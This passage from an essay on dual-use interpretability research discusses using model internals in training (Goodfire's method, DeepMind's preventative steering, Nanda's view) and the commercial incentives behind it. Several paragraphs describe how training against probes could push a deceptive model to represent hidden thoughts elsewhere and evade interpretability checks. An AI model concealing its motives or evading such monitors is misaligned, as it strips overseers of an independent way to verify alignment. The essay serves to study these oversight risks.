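Goodfire accepts that many such methods fail, and says this is because they work against the training process. If the data require a model to learn a concept and developers block one way of representing it, the model will eventually learn another. Goodfire expects its own method, which keeps only chosen parts of each change to the model, to avoid this because nothing in training rewards the model for hiding a thought. The forum post that describes the danger acknowledges this difference but leaves open whether it is enough. Much depends on how well researchers understand the parts, because an unwanted trait could still develop in a part they have labelled wrongly.

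DeepMind's team takes a middle position. It expects strong enough training pressure to make any of these methods fail, but is more hopeful about gentle ones that favour one solution over another when both fit the data. In "preventative steering", for example, developers add an unwanted trait to the model's activations during training and remove it afterwards. Because the trait is already present, training puts less pressure on the model to learn it. The team warns that developers should always compare such methods with improving the training data, which is often hard to outperform.

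In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), Nanda argues that researchers should at least find out whether using model internals in training works. He doesn't know whether doing this on frontier models would be good overall, but he thinks it could help a lot and that several safety groups already study it. A critic replied in the comments that the real complaint was about Goodfire selling such methods to frontier companies, because safety researchers need interpretability as an independent test of alignment. Nanda said he would be surprised if that were Goodfire's plan.

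Someone who fears losing control of AI has the most reason to worry about interpretability tools becoming less reliable. If a model is deceptive, its answers are poor evidence about its motives, and the tools may offer the only independent check. Nobody has a reliable list of deceptive models to test the tools on, so a decline in their reliability could go unnoticed. Better control over training could also make frontier models more capable.

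Someone who fears misuse can accept more of this risk, because a company that trains a model with a detector of harmful requests can later test the detector on requests that people have already labelled, and replace it if it has stopped working. This person worries more about cheaper training. Goodfire also wants interpretability to make distillation more efficient, which would mainly help small developers.

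Developers could compromise by training with some tools and keeping others for testing. This works only if the tools fail in different ways. Two probes that read the same activations may both miss a thought that the model now represents elsewhere, so a developer would need a test that works quite differently, and would have to avoid using it in training even when a deadline approached.

### What companies pay for

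Many interpretability researchers work for companies that sell AI or for start-ups that need customers, so financial incentives may draw them towards dual-use work. A company has more reason to fund a project that improves its product, and researchers who want influence will learn to propose such projects. Each project may have a plausible safety benefit, but together they can shift the field towards making models more capable or cheaper. Prestige can have the same effect, since capabilities researchers tend to admire the interpretability work that helps them most.

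Goodfire's finances show why people worry. The company announced its plan to shape training at the same time as a $150 million investment that valued it at $1.25 billion, according to *Don't Fight Backprop*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with two of its leaders. A commenter in the forum thread *themanxloiner's shortform* assumed that the investors must see a way to profit, and thought that most of the money was in training frontier models. Goodfire had said that it didn't expect its techniques to be used there. The commenter gave this some weight but was still confused about where else the profit would come from.

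*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* addresses the suspicion that its authors changed direction to prove themselves useful to Google. They answer that they have a lot of freedom to pursue long-term goals, and that people outside AI companies, including Casper, have argued for similar priorities. The outside support is the stronger evidence, since researchers can feel completely free even if a company hired them because their interests suited it.

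Another objection to commercially useful safety work is that companies would do it anyway. Nanda disagrees, because large companies overlook many opportunities and tend to address problems only once they become urgent. They then choose the quickest fix, which is usually to add more training data. He thinks this often works but would fail against deception, so someone has to develop alternatives beforehand.

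If Nanda is wrong and the company would have done the work just as soon, a safety researcher who does it adds little safety or spillover and has mainly wasted time. If he is right, the researcher is responsible for both the safety benefit and any capability gain that comes with it. Defenders of dual-use work therefore can't claim that their safety work was essential and that its spillover would have happened anyway, unless they can explain why a company would have found the capability gain without the safety benefit.

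Companies also have stronger commercial reasons to address some dangers than others. A company has good reason to stop criminals from using its own model, because it could be blamed for an attack, but much less reason to check whether a rival's open-weight model still contains dangerous knowledge. Customers complain about false statements and agents that ignore instructions, but they may be satisfied with a model that conceals its motives. Public and charitable funders can do the most good by working on problems that customers don't complain about, for example by paying for audits that might delay a profitable release.
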